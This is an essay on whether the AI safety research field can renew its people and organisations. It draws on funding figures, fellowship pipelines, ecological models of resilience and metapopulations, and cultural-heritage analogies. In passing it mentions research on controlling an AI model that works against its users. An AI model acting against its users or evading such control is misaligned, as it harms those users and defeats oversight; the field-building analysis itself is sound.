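# The sustainability of AI safety research: how the field renews its people and organisations

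## The AI safety field and what it would mean for it to last

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. On the technical side, interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained models, red-teamers attack models to find out how they fail, and others design training methods to make models act as their developers intend. On the policy side, people draft rules, standards and agreements between governments.

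Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and steers people into this work. Nearly everyone in the field has therefore joined since 2017, and no generation of its researchers has yet handed over to the next.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

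Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own safety teams. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The teams look small beside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic plane. Nonprofits do much of the remaining work. For example, Redwood Research studies how to keep a model under control even if it is working against its users, and Epoch AI publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. University groups usually form around one or two professors. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

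Other organisations exist for field-building, which means enlarging or strengthening a field by training people, funding them or founding organisations, rather than doing its research. In practice the two overlap. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort the papers that three large machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The organisation credited with the most safety papers was MATS, a training programme, with 48, while Google DeepMind had 42. The crediting rules favour MATS, because a company is credited with a paper only if its own authors led the work. Google DeepMind's count rises to 107 if it includes every safety paper with a Google DeepMind author.

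AI labs pay for their own safety teams. Most other funding is philanthropic, and most of that comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders and uses a slightly wider definition, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $409 million. That is about 70% of the listed total, though many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses and some money is listed twice.

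Among the remaining funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026, but the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Industry also funds some outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of grants totalling more than $5 million.

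A single organisation may draw on several of these sources. The research nonprofit FAR.AI lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). University groups often rely on smaller sums for particular projects. For example, Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports that three computer scientists won $500,000 from the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

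### From a first course to mentoring others

Many people enter the field through an introductory course or a student group. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Some of them would have joined the field anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes, for illustration, that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which would make BlueDot responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and it can be a small fraction of the number of participants who go on to work in the field.

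The next step after the course is a fellowship, a paid and mentored placement of a few months in research or policy. MATS, the leading technical fellowship, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. That is a very large intake for a field that had somewhat over a thousand full-time workers in 2025.

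The next step is a job, if there is one. After some years in the job, a researcher may begin to supervise newcomers who are starting on the same path. Supervision is the hardest step to see from outside, and it may be the weakest. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes manage because somebody has to.

### Survival and renewal

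Two hypothetical fields each have ten organisations and a hundred researchers. Field A keeps all ten organisations open but trains no one, and every year 8% of its researchers retire or leave for other work. In Field B, four organisations close in one year and six open.

One standard of sustainability is the survival of incumbents, the organisations already established in a field. Field A has a perfect record on it, and Field B has lost two-fifths of what it had. The other standard is renewal: a field lasts if it produces new researchers, mentors and organisations at least as fast as it loses them. By that measure Field B is in decent shape with its twelve organisations. Field A is down to 66 researchers after five years, 43 after ten and 19 after twenty, all still working under the same ten names. (Ecologists draw a similar line, between a system that returns to its old state after a shock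 and one that goes on working with different members.)

However, if Field B's six new organisations hired only people from the four that closed, the field gained no one. Something similar happens in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution adds to a count of organisations founded, but Irving does not add to a count of people joining the field, because he was publishing on AI safety by 2018.

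Funders have argued for renewal. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, says, "An ecosystem needs institutions, and institutions need founders." *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* adds that organisations take time to build, and that a large grant to an established organisation depends on the small early grants that got it started. Both funders were looking for founders or donors, and neither offers evidence that fields do better when they replace their organisations than when they keep them.

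So renewal is a hypothesis that evidence could contradict. If sciences that lost their leading people never made up the loss, however many newcomers arrived, that would be strong evidence for protecting incumbents. Coefficient Giving is betting on both standards. Alongside the money for Resolution, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI.

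### What one would have to measure

The founding rate is the number of organisations that open in a year divided by the number that existed at the start of that year. The closure rate is the number that close divided by the same total. Field B's rates were 60% and 40%. Real cases are harder to classify. In August 2026 EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a seed grant of about $0.9 million from the old fund's money. A researcher could count this as a closure and a founding or as a change of name, and the choice affects both rates.

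Rates for organisations leave out the people. Retention is the share of people who entered the field and still work in it after a stated time. Without the stated time the figure means little, since 80% after one year and 80% after ten describe very different fields. Then there is the share of entrants who go on to become mentors. Put together with retention, it gives a reproduction number, R, the average number of new mentors that one mentor produces over a career:

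R = (newcomers supervised over a career) × (share who stay) × (share of stayers who become mentors)

Suppose a mentor supervises 12 newcomers, half of them stay, and a fifth of those who stay become mentors. R is then 12 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2, and each generation of mentors is a little larger than the last. If retention slips from 50% to 40%, R falls to 0.96 and each generation is slightly smaller. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in retention can determine whether mentors replace themselves. R leaves out people who arrive from other fields already able to mentor, so a field could have an R below 1 for years and still grow by recruiting senior people from elsewhere in computer science.

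Variety in funders and approaches also matters. A field could do well on every rate above and still collapse in a single year if all its organisations depended on one donor, or on one research idea that turned out to be wrong. Approaches are harder to count than donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a chronology of the field's research directions, finds that they rarely die out. More often, another direction absorbs them or they become less prominent, so an organisation's ideas may survive its closure. But the chronology includes only the events its compilers happened to collect, so it is a poor guide to how many people still work on each direction.

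### The case for incumbents

Much of what a research group knows is tacit, such as which experiments are worth running or when a surprising result is probably a bug. People learn this by working alongside someone who already knows it, and if a team breaks up, rebuilding that knowledge elsewhere may take years.

Incumbents also have access to computing power and the newest models. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* argued in 2024 that safety researchers who wanted very large amounts of computing power would have to work for the big companies. That claim now looks too strong, because Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets, and in the conference data, frontier-lab researchers are co-authors on many papers that outsiders led. Still, an outsider who needs a lab's help to study its newest model can do so only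 while the lab is willing. Reputation also favours incumbents, since funders give the largest sums to teams they already believe in, and a newcomer has no record to show.

Another worry is that growth is the wrong goal. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* recommends better and more relevant work over simply adding papers and researchers, but its classification doesn't measure a paper's impact, so this is advice more than a finding. 80,000 Hours reports a stronger criticism, that the field has so far done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. On that view, the field would do more harm if it renewed itself efficiently.

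The field may also not have time to renew itself. Coefficient Giving thinks AI able to transform society could arrive within the next few years. If so, a reproduction number measured over whole careers matters much less than whether the present teams stay open and keep working through 2028 or so. This seems the most serious objection to the renewal standard, but its strength depends on a forecast about which experts disagree widely.

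### Where the field ends

All of these quantities depend on how the field is defined. The figure of just over a thousand people covers those who work full time on risks from advanced AI, most of whom would describe their work as AI safety. Other definitions include far more people.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on making AI safe, robust or aligned. They selected these from 2,783 papers found by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and following up the references around 11 influential papers. They then sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a standard engineering concern. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the safety engineering long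 practised in aviation or medicine, and that people who don't share the worry about extinction belong in the field. This result partly reflects where they searched, since they left out most preprints and all of the online forums where the self-described safety community does much of its arguing. Their search also stopped in November 2023.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a still broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that there is no accepted standard for what counts, and includes research into making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Under that definition, ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, a 21% share, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The ten most productive organisations are all universities or large companies.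 Public policy research is less likely to qualify, however, and many safety nonprofits work on policy, so the broad field doesn't fully contain the narrow one.

The conference data also show this gap. Recognised safety organisations or funders backed 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, and 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but even so, most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that call themselves the field.

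Suppose a safety nonprofit with ten researchers closes and all ten move to university labs that study robustness. A narrow count of the field would fall by one organisation and perhaps ten people, while a broad count would barely change. If a big engineering department stopped studying robustness, the loss would appear almost entirely in the broad count.

The narrow field may not be able to draw replacements freely from the broad one, as evidence on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased systems, suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and a handful of authors supplied much of the connection between the two. Co-authorship is only a rough guide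 to who could supervise whom, but a spare mentor in one community is probably not much use to a newcomer in the other, and a combined count of mentors would hide the shortage.

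## Ecological models of how organisations and researchers replace themselves

Ecologists have long studied how a system persists while its members come and go, as a forest can outlast all its trees. Some of their models can be used to compare protecting existing members with replacing them, in numerical terms. They built these models for insects, fish and grasses, so each one needs checking before anyone applies it to laboratories and researchers.

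### Engineering and ecological resilience

Ecologists once used the word "stability" for several different properties. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling proposed dividing these into two in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between its populations.

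One of Holling's examples is the forest of eastern Canada, where balsam fir grows alongside spruce and birch. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on these trees, is very rare most of the time. But when several dry years coincide with plenty of mature fir, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the fir. This had happened six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out the spruce and birch. An outbreak gives them room again, and young fir grows back underneath. The forest has very low stability by Holling's definition, but all its species are still there. He argued that they persist because of these fluctuations, since without outbreaks the fir would eliminate its competitors.

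The lake trout of Lake Michigan had the opposite problem. Catches varied around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, with no obvious sign of trouble. They rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The sea lamprey, an invading predator, probably triggered the collapse. Lampreys were few at the time, but Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to absorb even a small extra loss. In other parts of the Great Lakes, herring and whitefish failed to recover even after fishing eased.

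Later, Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two properties the names most people now use. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to the old state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes. Both terms have since spread beyond forests and lakes. For example, the US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) applies ecological resilience to systems that include people as well as nature.

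The distinction between engineering and ecological resilience only partly matches the distinction between the survival of incumbents and renewal. A field in which four of ten organisations closed and four new ones opened within a year would have good engineering resilience but poor survival of incumbents. Ecological resilience is closer to renewal, but it requires the relationships within the system to persist. If product testers gradually took over all the jobs in a safety field, the headcount would stay the same but the field would have become something else. A measure of renewal therefore has to account for what the newcomers work on.

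In his second paper, Holling mostly warns against making a system too steady. On the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze intensely and then move on. Some of the grasses have deep roots and survive both grazing and drought. Others grow faster and are more attractive to grazers, but die in a drought. The bursts of grazing held back the fast growers, so both kinds survived. Ranchers then replaced the herds with cattle that grazed at a moderate, constant level. The fast growers took over and the land became more productive, until a drought came and woody shrubs replaced the grass.

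A funder could have a similar effect on a research field. Ten years of dependable money from one donor would favour organisations that put all their effort into research over those that spent some of it finding a second source of income. The field would produce more research but suffer more damage if the donor left. This prediction rests only on an analogy, but researchers could test it by checking whether organisations with long, steady grants have fewer other funders than similar organisations without them.

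Holling himself went further and concluded that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. Part of his evidence is the range of body temperatures that animals can survive. The range is about 40 degrees Celsius for land animals that don't regulate their temperature, 30 for aquatic animals that don't, and 20 for birds and mammals, which do. These three groups differ in many other ways, so comparing them is weak support for "inevitably". Holling also pointed out that birds and mammals have done extremely well. He attributed this to five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporation to heat production, that keep their temperature steady without depending on any one of them. If that is right, steady funding is dangerous mainly when it comes from a single source.

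### Levins's model of empty and occupied places

Holling noticed that when a badly disturbed system does recover, it is usually because organisms return from elsewhere. He described a laboratory experiment with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they feed on. When the mites could move freely around a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters added barriers that slowed movement, both species persisted, because mites from one part could recolonise another where they had died out.

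In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins, who was working on insect pests in farm fields, reduced this process to one equation. He imagined a region with many places where a species could live, each of them either occupied or empty. He called the whole set of local populations a metapopulation. If p is the share of places that the species occupies, then, as Robledo and Bustamante (2025), in *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model to time varying colonization and extinction rates*, set it out,

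dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

The left side is the rate at which p changes. Occupied places become empty at the rate ep, where e is the extinction rate. The gains depend on the colonisation rate, c, on how many occupied places can send out colonists, p, and on how many places are empty, 1 − p. In a research field, a place would be an opening for an organisation, with enough money, staff and useful work to keep it going. Colonisation would be the founding of an organisation, and extinction would be its closure.

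The share p settles where gains equal losses. Dividing both by p gives c(1 − p) = e, so the equilibrium is p = 1 − e/c. This equilibrium is positive only if c is larger than e; otherwise the species dies out everywhere.

Suppose c is 0.30 a year and e is 0.06. The equilibrium is then 1 − 0.06/0.30, or 0.80, so in a field with 50 places, 40 would have an organisation. Each year, an average of 2.4 organisations would close (0.06 × 40) and 2.4 would open (0.30 × 40 × 0.20).

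Then a shock leaves only 10% of the places occupied. The time that the field takes to get from a share p₀ back to a share p₁ is

t = ln[p₁(K − p₀) / (p₀(K − p₁))] / (c − e)

where K is the equilibrium. To get from 10% back to 50% takes ln(11.67)/0.24, or about 10.2 years. The table compares this with three ways of improving the field. All the rates are invented.

| Change | c | e | Long-run share occupied | Years from 10% to 50% |
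|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.06 | 80% | 10.2 |
| Extinction rate halved | 0.30 | 0.03 | 90% | 8.5 |
| Colonisation rate doubled | 0.60 | 0.06 | 90% | 4.3 |
| Colonisation rate raised by 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 82% | 9.0 |

Halving the closure rate e and doubling the colonisation rate c lead to the same long-run share, because the equilibrium depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But they differ in how quickly the field recovers. When most places are empty, the number of organisations grows at a rate of roughly c − e. Halving e raises that rate from 0.24 to 0.27, and doubling c raises it to 0.54. So if a funder wants a field to recover quickly from a shock, doubling the colonisation rate helps far more than halving the closure rate.

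However, this comparison assumes that doubling c takes as much effort as halving e. Halving e lowers it by 0.03, while doubling c raises it by 0.30, ten times as much. If a funder could change either rate by 0.03 for the same money, reducing closures would be better on both counts, as the last row of the table shows. Nobody has good estimates of what it costs to change either rate in AI safety, so we can't use the model to decide whether the next grant should go to a founder or to an incumbent.

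Existing organisations also matter because new ones come from them. In Levins's equation, foundings are proportional to p, and if p reaches zero the field never recovers. If the shock had left 20% of the places occupied instead of 10%, the field would have reached 50% in 6.7 years, 3.5 years sooner. Halving the closure rate after the shock would have saved half as much time. Keeping a few more organisations open through a crisis may therefore speed recovery more than a general effort to reduce closures afterwards.

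### What the rates look like in ordinary years

In the model, the founding rate is c(1 − p), not the colonisation rate c itself. It falls as the places fill up, and at equilibrium it equals the closure rate.

This makes counts from quiet years hard to interpret. Two fields might both have an e of 0.06, while one has a c of 0.30 and the other a c of 0.60. At equilibrium each would open and close 6% of its organisations a year, so their records would look the same, but the first would take 10.2 years to recover from the shock and the second 4.3. A low founding rate in AI safety could mean that few people are able to found organisations, or that the field has already filled most of the available places.

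Rates also vary from year to year. Robledo and Bustamante modelled this variation and showed that a species' survival depends on the long-run average of the difference between the two rates. In one of their simulations, the colonisation rate c averages 2.5 and the extinction rate e averages 2, and both follow a regular cycle. The species persists even though e is higher than c for part of each cycle. When they lowered the average of c to 1.5, the species died out despite periods when c was higher than e. By this reasoning, a few bad years don't prove that a field is failing.

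Irregular cases are harder to analyse. If extinction dominates for some very long periods and colonisation for others, the average may depend on which period one looks at. For those cases, Robledo and Bustamante could prove only that the occupied share keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero. In the model, the share can recover from one in a million, but a field of fifty organisations would have none left at that level.

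Levins had found a related problem when extinction rates vary at random. If e has a mean and a variance, the most likely share of occupied places is 1 − (mean + variance)/c, so variance lowers the share just as a higher average closure rate would. If e in the example above still averages 0.06 but has a variance of 0.04, the most likely share drops from 80% to about 67%. A field whose closures all come in the same year, as they might if it relied on one donor, is worse off than one that loses the same number gradually.

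### A reproduction number for researchers

Levins's equation describes the number of organisations. The nearest equivalent for people is the basic reproduction number, R₀, from epidemiology, which is the average number of people that one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) applied the idea to universities in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*. They estimated that a US engineering professor graduates 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of the 7.8 can replace the professor, so about 12.8% of graduates can get an academic position.

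Later data give nearly the same answer. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) uses yearly totals for US engineering departments from 2006 to 2021. It divides the number of new PhDs by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplies by an average career length of 20 years. The result, R₀, averaged 8.1, so about one graduate in eight could get such a post. R₀ rose until 2014 and then stayed roughly flat.

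These figures are for engineering, not US academia as a whole. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimated one tenure-track position for every 6.3 graduates in biomedicine. Within engineering, Roy and colleagues found averages from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering. Some of that spread comes from how universities label their departments; the average for civil and environmental engineering combined is 6.3.

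Larson and colleagues' R₀ of 7.8 counts graduates, most of whom never become professors, so it doesn't mean that the number of professors grows almost eightfold in each generation. R counts only the graduates who become mentors themselves. If the number of professorships is fixed, R has to be 1, which means that 12.8% of graduates become professors (7.8 × 12.8% = 1).

Larson's 7.8 corresponds to the number of newcomers that one mentor supervises over a career. Splitting that number into trainees per year, m, and years as a mentor, T, turns the earlier formula for R into

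R = m × T × s × g

where s is retention and g is the share of stayers who become mentors. Suppose that a mentor takes on two trainees a year for five years, that 80% of them stay, and that 10% of the stayers become mentors. R is then 2 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8. After five generations, 100 mentors would have become 33. If 15% of the stayers become mentors instead, R is 1.2 and the 100 become 249. The difference between decline and growth here is one stayer in twenty.

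Training more people doesn't always raise R, because g depends on how many senior posts there are. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* models the ages at which universities hire professors. In its model, openings arise only when professors leave or universities add posts, so extra graduates compete for openings without creating any. If an AI safety programme doubles m while the number of mentoring posts stays the same, g halves and R doesn't change. More training raises R only if there is a shortage of people who could fill senior posts, or if some trainees create posts by founding organisations.

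Growth can also inflate g. In a field that doubles its senior posts every few years, many people get promoted early. Once the growth stops, openings come mainly from people leaving, and a smaller share of those who stay can move up. An R measured during a boom in AI safety would therefore overstate how well the field could replace its mentors under a flat budget.

R also measures only how many trainees become mentors. A critic in the science magazine Discover objected to Larson's analysis, arguing that many PhD graduates don't want to be professors. If so, a healthy academic system needs an R₀ above 1, perhaps far above. Larson and colleagues had acknowledged that some people opt out, but they didn't estimate how many. In AI safety, someone who leaves research to write regulation for a government adds nothing to R but may still be among the most useful people a programme has trained.

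An average can also hide how much a field depends on a few people. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that 20% of US universities trained nearly 80% of the tenure-track professors hired from 2011 to 2020. Suppose that 10 of a field's 100 mentors produce eight new mentors each, and the other 90 produce an average of 0.44 each. R is 1.2, so the field grows, but if those ten leave, R falls to 0.44 and the field shrinks.

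If three mentors share a trainee, each should be credited with a third of that person, or the trainee will be counted three times. R has no unit of time, so annual growth also depends on how long a trainee takes to become a mentor. With an R of 1.2, the number of mentors grows by about 3% a year if that takes six years, and by about 1.5% if it takes twelve. If time is short, this delay matters at least as much as R.

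### Variety as insurance

Levins's equation and the reproduction number both treat members of a system as interchangeable. A separate ecological theory, the insurance hypothesis, explains why differences between members matter. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau gave it a mathematical form in 1999. Species respond differently to changes in their environment. If a dry year is bad for one plant and good for another, the total growth of a meadow varies less than the growth of either plant. An ecosystem with more species can also be more productive on average, because it is more likely to contain some that do well in whatever conditions arise.

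The protection depends on how closely the species fluctuate together, and the same applies to research organisations. Suppose ten organisations are of equal size, and the output of each has a standard deviation of 40% from year to year. If their outputs vary independently, the standard deviation of total output is 12.6%. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, it is 29.7%, and if the correlation is 0.9, it is 38.2%, which is hardly better than having one organisation. Adding more organisations of the same kind doesn't help much, since a hundred of them with a correlation of 0.5 would still have a standard deviation of 28.4%.

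Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues introduced the term response diversity in 2003 for the variety that provides this protection. It means differences in how species that do the same job react to the same change. Holling's 1996 paper gives an example, though it uses the broader term functional diversity. In the forests of eastern Canada, 35 bird species eat insect larvae and so affect when budworm outbreaks occur. Some eat a modest amount whether larvae are rare or common, while others eat a great deal within a narrow range of densities. The species also prefer different habitats. A change that drives away several of them may leave the rest eating larvae as before. Holling compared the birds to an investor's portfolio.

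A field can have variety without much response diversity. A nonprofit that studies the inner workings of models and another that drafts treaties do different jobs, so neither can take over if the other closes. Two teams that study how to control untrustworthy models could cover for each other, but only if the same event wouldn't close both. If one depends on grants from Coefficient Giving and the other on university salaries, the second would keep working after Coefficient Giving stopped funding the first.

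By this measure AI safety may be less well insured than one would expect from the number of its funders. Dustin Moskovitz now supplies money to both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the two are less independent than they look. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and a slump in the AI industry could shrink both that wealth and the frontier labs' safety teams at the same time. A list of funders should therefore include what would make each of them stop giving.

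A funder who supports a second team on one problem has less money to fund a first team on another. The insurance hypothesis gives a reason to fund backup teams, but it doesn't establish how many to fund. That depends on how likely the first team is to fail and whether a second would survive the same event.

### Legitimacy and competition

In Levins's equation, existing organisations seed new ones but also take up the places where new ones could form. The sociologists Michael Hannan, John Freeman and Glenn Carroll reached a similar view through organisational ecology, which they developed from the 1970s to study whole populations of organisations, such as labour unions and newspapers, over long periods. They proposed that the rates of founding and closure depend on density, the number of organisations of the same kind that already exist.

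When there are very few organisations of a given type, outsiders are unsure how to judge them. Banks or donors hesitate, and good candidates take more familiar jobs. Each new organisation makes the type a little more legitimate, so foundings rise and closures fall. Once nearly everyone accepts the type, each new organisation mainly adds competition for money and staff, so foundings fall and closures rise.

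In a simple version, with numbers that are again invented, a field with N organisations has 0.2 × N × exp(−N²/20,000) foundings a year. The factor N stands for legitimacy and the exponential for competition. With 50 organisations there are about 9 foundings a year, with 100 there are 12, and with 200 there are 5. Foundings also rise and then fall in Levins's equation, peaking at 50% occupancy. So a rise and fall in foundings isn't enough to show that legitimacy was the cause. Critics of organisational ecology have made this complaint, since its studies often inferred legitimacy from the number of organisations instead of measuring it.

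Levins kept the closure rate e constant, while in organisational ecology closures are more common when there are few organisations. Recovery from a deep shock would then take longer than the 10.2 years in the example, and might not happen at all. Holling described the same danger in animals, which have trouble finding mates below some minimum density, so the population declines to extinction. The few safety organisations that survived a scandal could be in a similar position if donors and graduates no longer thought the work respectable.

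It is unclear from the theory whether AI safety is still gaining from legitimacy or already suffering from competition. The answer depends partly on what the organisations compete for. Funding is growing quickly but experienced managers are scarce, so competition for senior staff could hold back new organisations well before money runs short.

### Where research fields differ from habitats

Robledo and Bustamante list strict conditions for a classical metapopulation. The populations must be partly isolated from each other, and each must be able to sustain itself for several generations without newcomers. Local extinctions must happen over many generations, with migrants then refilling the empty places. AI safety doesn't meet these conditions, because its organisations constantly hire from each other and from the same fellowships, and the field is still in its first generation.

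When a laboratory closes, its staff usually look for other jobs, and some of them found new laboratories. A closure can therefore release founders into the field, whereas Levins's equation treats it like the extinction of an insect population, which leaves no survivors and removes a source of founders. The equation also omits mergers, which reduce the number of organisations even if everyone keeps their job.

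*Asymptotic behavior of a metapopulation model*, a mathematical paper on a more detailed version of the model, identifies two other weaknesses in Levins's version. The chance that a place gains colonists depends only on the overall share of occupied places, not on who is nearby, and the model ignores how many live in each occupied place. Both weaknesses matter for AI safety. A university group in a city with no other safety researchers will probably seed fewer organisations than one with several nearby, and a richly funded organisation such as Resolution would count the same as a two-person nonprofit.

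Unlike insects, people can also plan. A donor might save money in good years and use it to pay founders after a collapse, so that the colonisation rate is highest when the field most needs it. But donors can also panic and leave together, which would lower the rate at the worst moment. The model holds c constant and so leaves out these decisions, which could make recovery much faster or much slower than it implies.

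The biggest difference is probably that funders largely decide how many organisations a field can support, whereas Levins took the number of habitable places as given. Suppose a donor leaves the example field and half of its 50 places stop being viable. The fraction of the original places that are both viable and empty is now 0.5 − p, so the equation becomes dp/dt = cp(0.5 − p) − ep, and the equilibrium falls to 0.5 − 0.06/0.30 = 0.30. The field shrinks from 40 organisations to 15. It loses more than 60% of its organisations, although only half the places were removed, because each founder now has fewer openings to find. If only 10 of the 50 places remained viable, the field would eventually disappear, even though each of those ten could still support an organisation.

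By the same calculation, a funder who increases the places from 50 to 75 raises the number of organisations from 40 to 65, if the rates stay the same. With only 50 places, even a closure rate of zero could add only ten organisations. For a field that depends on grants, whether there will be places in ten years may matter more than the balance between foundings and closures, and none of these models predicts whether those places will exist.

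Resilience can also be a bad thing. Holling noted that people have easily driven fish stocks to extinction but have found it extremely difficult to eradicate the insects that eat their crops. Crop pests are resilient because they vary a lot from place to place and recolonise quickly, the same qualities that would help a research field renew itself. A damaged system can be resilient too. On some cattle lands in the western United States, trees and shrubs replaced grass, and a 17-year experiment found that removing the cattle didn't bring the grass back; people had to remove the trees.

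A research field could get stuck in a similar way. Mentors tend to train people in the methods they know, and those trainees later sit on hiring panels and review grants. If a method turned out to be useless for making AI safe, a high reproduction number among the people who use it would make it harder to abandon. In that case, the field might benefit if a few established organisations closed.

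## What cultural policy means by sustaining a practice

About every twenty years, carpenters at Ise, in central Japan, build a copy of the country's most revered Shinto shrine beside the old one, which workers then take down. *Ise Jingu (long version)*, from Japan's land and tourism ministry (MLIT), dates the custom to 690. The rebuilding covers the two main shrines and fourteen affiliated ones. One round costs US$390 million and takes about nine years, according to an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post. Smithsonian Magazine reports that preparing the timber alone takes four years.

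The main buildings at Ise Jingu are never much more than twenty years old, but the design is ancient and there are still people who can build it. A carpenter who joins one rebuilding at 25 can lead the next at 45 and advise on a third at 65. Kawai Takami, a carpenter interviewed by Kyoto Journal, worked on the 62nd rebuilding and now teaches younger craftsmen. In Nikkei Asia's *A virtuous circle*, a spokesman for the shrine says the repetition is partly to pass the traditions down. Training carpenters may not be why the cycle lasts twenty years, though. The spokesman also says that a thatched roof wears out in about that time, and Visit Mie's tourism page *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* lists training carpenters as one of several theories.

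The cycle has also been less regular than its reputation suggests. The 62nd rebuilding was in 2013, an average of one every 21.7 years since 690. Much of the delay came in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when civil war stopped the rebuilding of the main shrines for more than 120 years. Nobody who had worked on the last rebuilding before the gap could have taught anyone who worked on the first one after it. Carpenters presumably kept the skills alive by working on other shrines and temples, so the cycle at Ise can't be all that preserved them.

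Ise shows that a practice can outlive every object it produces. It is weaker evidence that a practice can outlive its institutions, because the shrine, the institution that commissions the work, has lasted throughout.

### Safeguarding as transmission

Much of heritage law protects objects and places, such as the monuments and landscapes covered by a 1972 convention of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) instead covers practices, knowledge and skills, including oral traditions, performing arts and crafts. Under its definition, communities pass this heritage from generation to generation and constantly recreate it in response to their surroundings and history. A song tradition can therefore change a good deal and still count as the same tradition.

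The Convention defines safeguarding as "measures aimed at ensuring the viability of the intangible cultural heritage". These include documentation and research, as well as transmission, particularly through formal and informal education. If all the singers in a tradition died, an archive might still hold excellent recordings, but the tradition would hardly be viable.

Institutions are mainly a means of sustaining a practice. Under the Convention, governments should create or strengthen institutions for training and transmission, and involve the communities that maintain the heritage in managing it. By this standard, a conservatoire that stayed open for a century but stopped teaching the local style would have failed to sustain that style, even if its finances were sound.

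"Viability" is a vague term. Smeets (2025) points out in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention* that the Convention defines only three terms: intangible heritage, safeguarding and "States Parties" (the countries bound by it). Suppose a style of weaving has forty elderly masters and three apprentices. The Convention provides a list for heritage in urgent need of safeguarding, but its text gives no threshold for deciding whether the weaving belongs on it.

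### Throsby's principles

The Australian economist David Throsby defined cultural capital as assets that have cultural value on top of any financial value. Macquarie University, where he works, gives heritage buildings and works of art as examples. Inherited knowledge counts too, and like a building it deteriorates if nobody maintains it.

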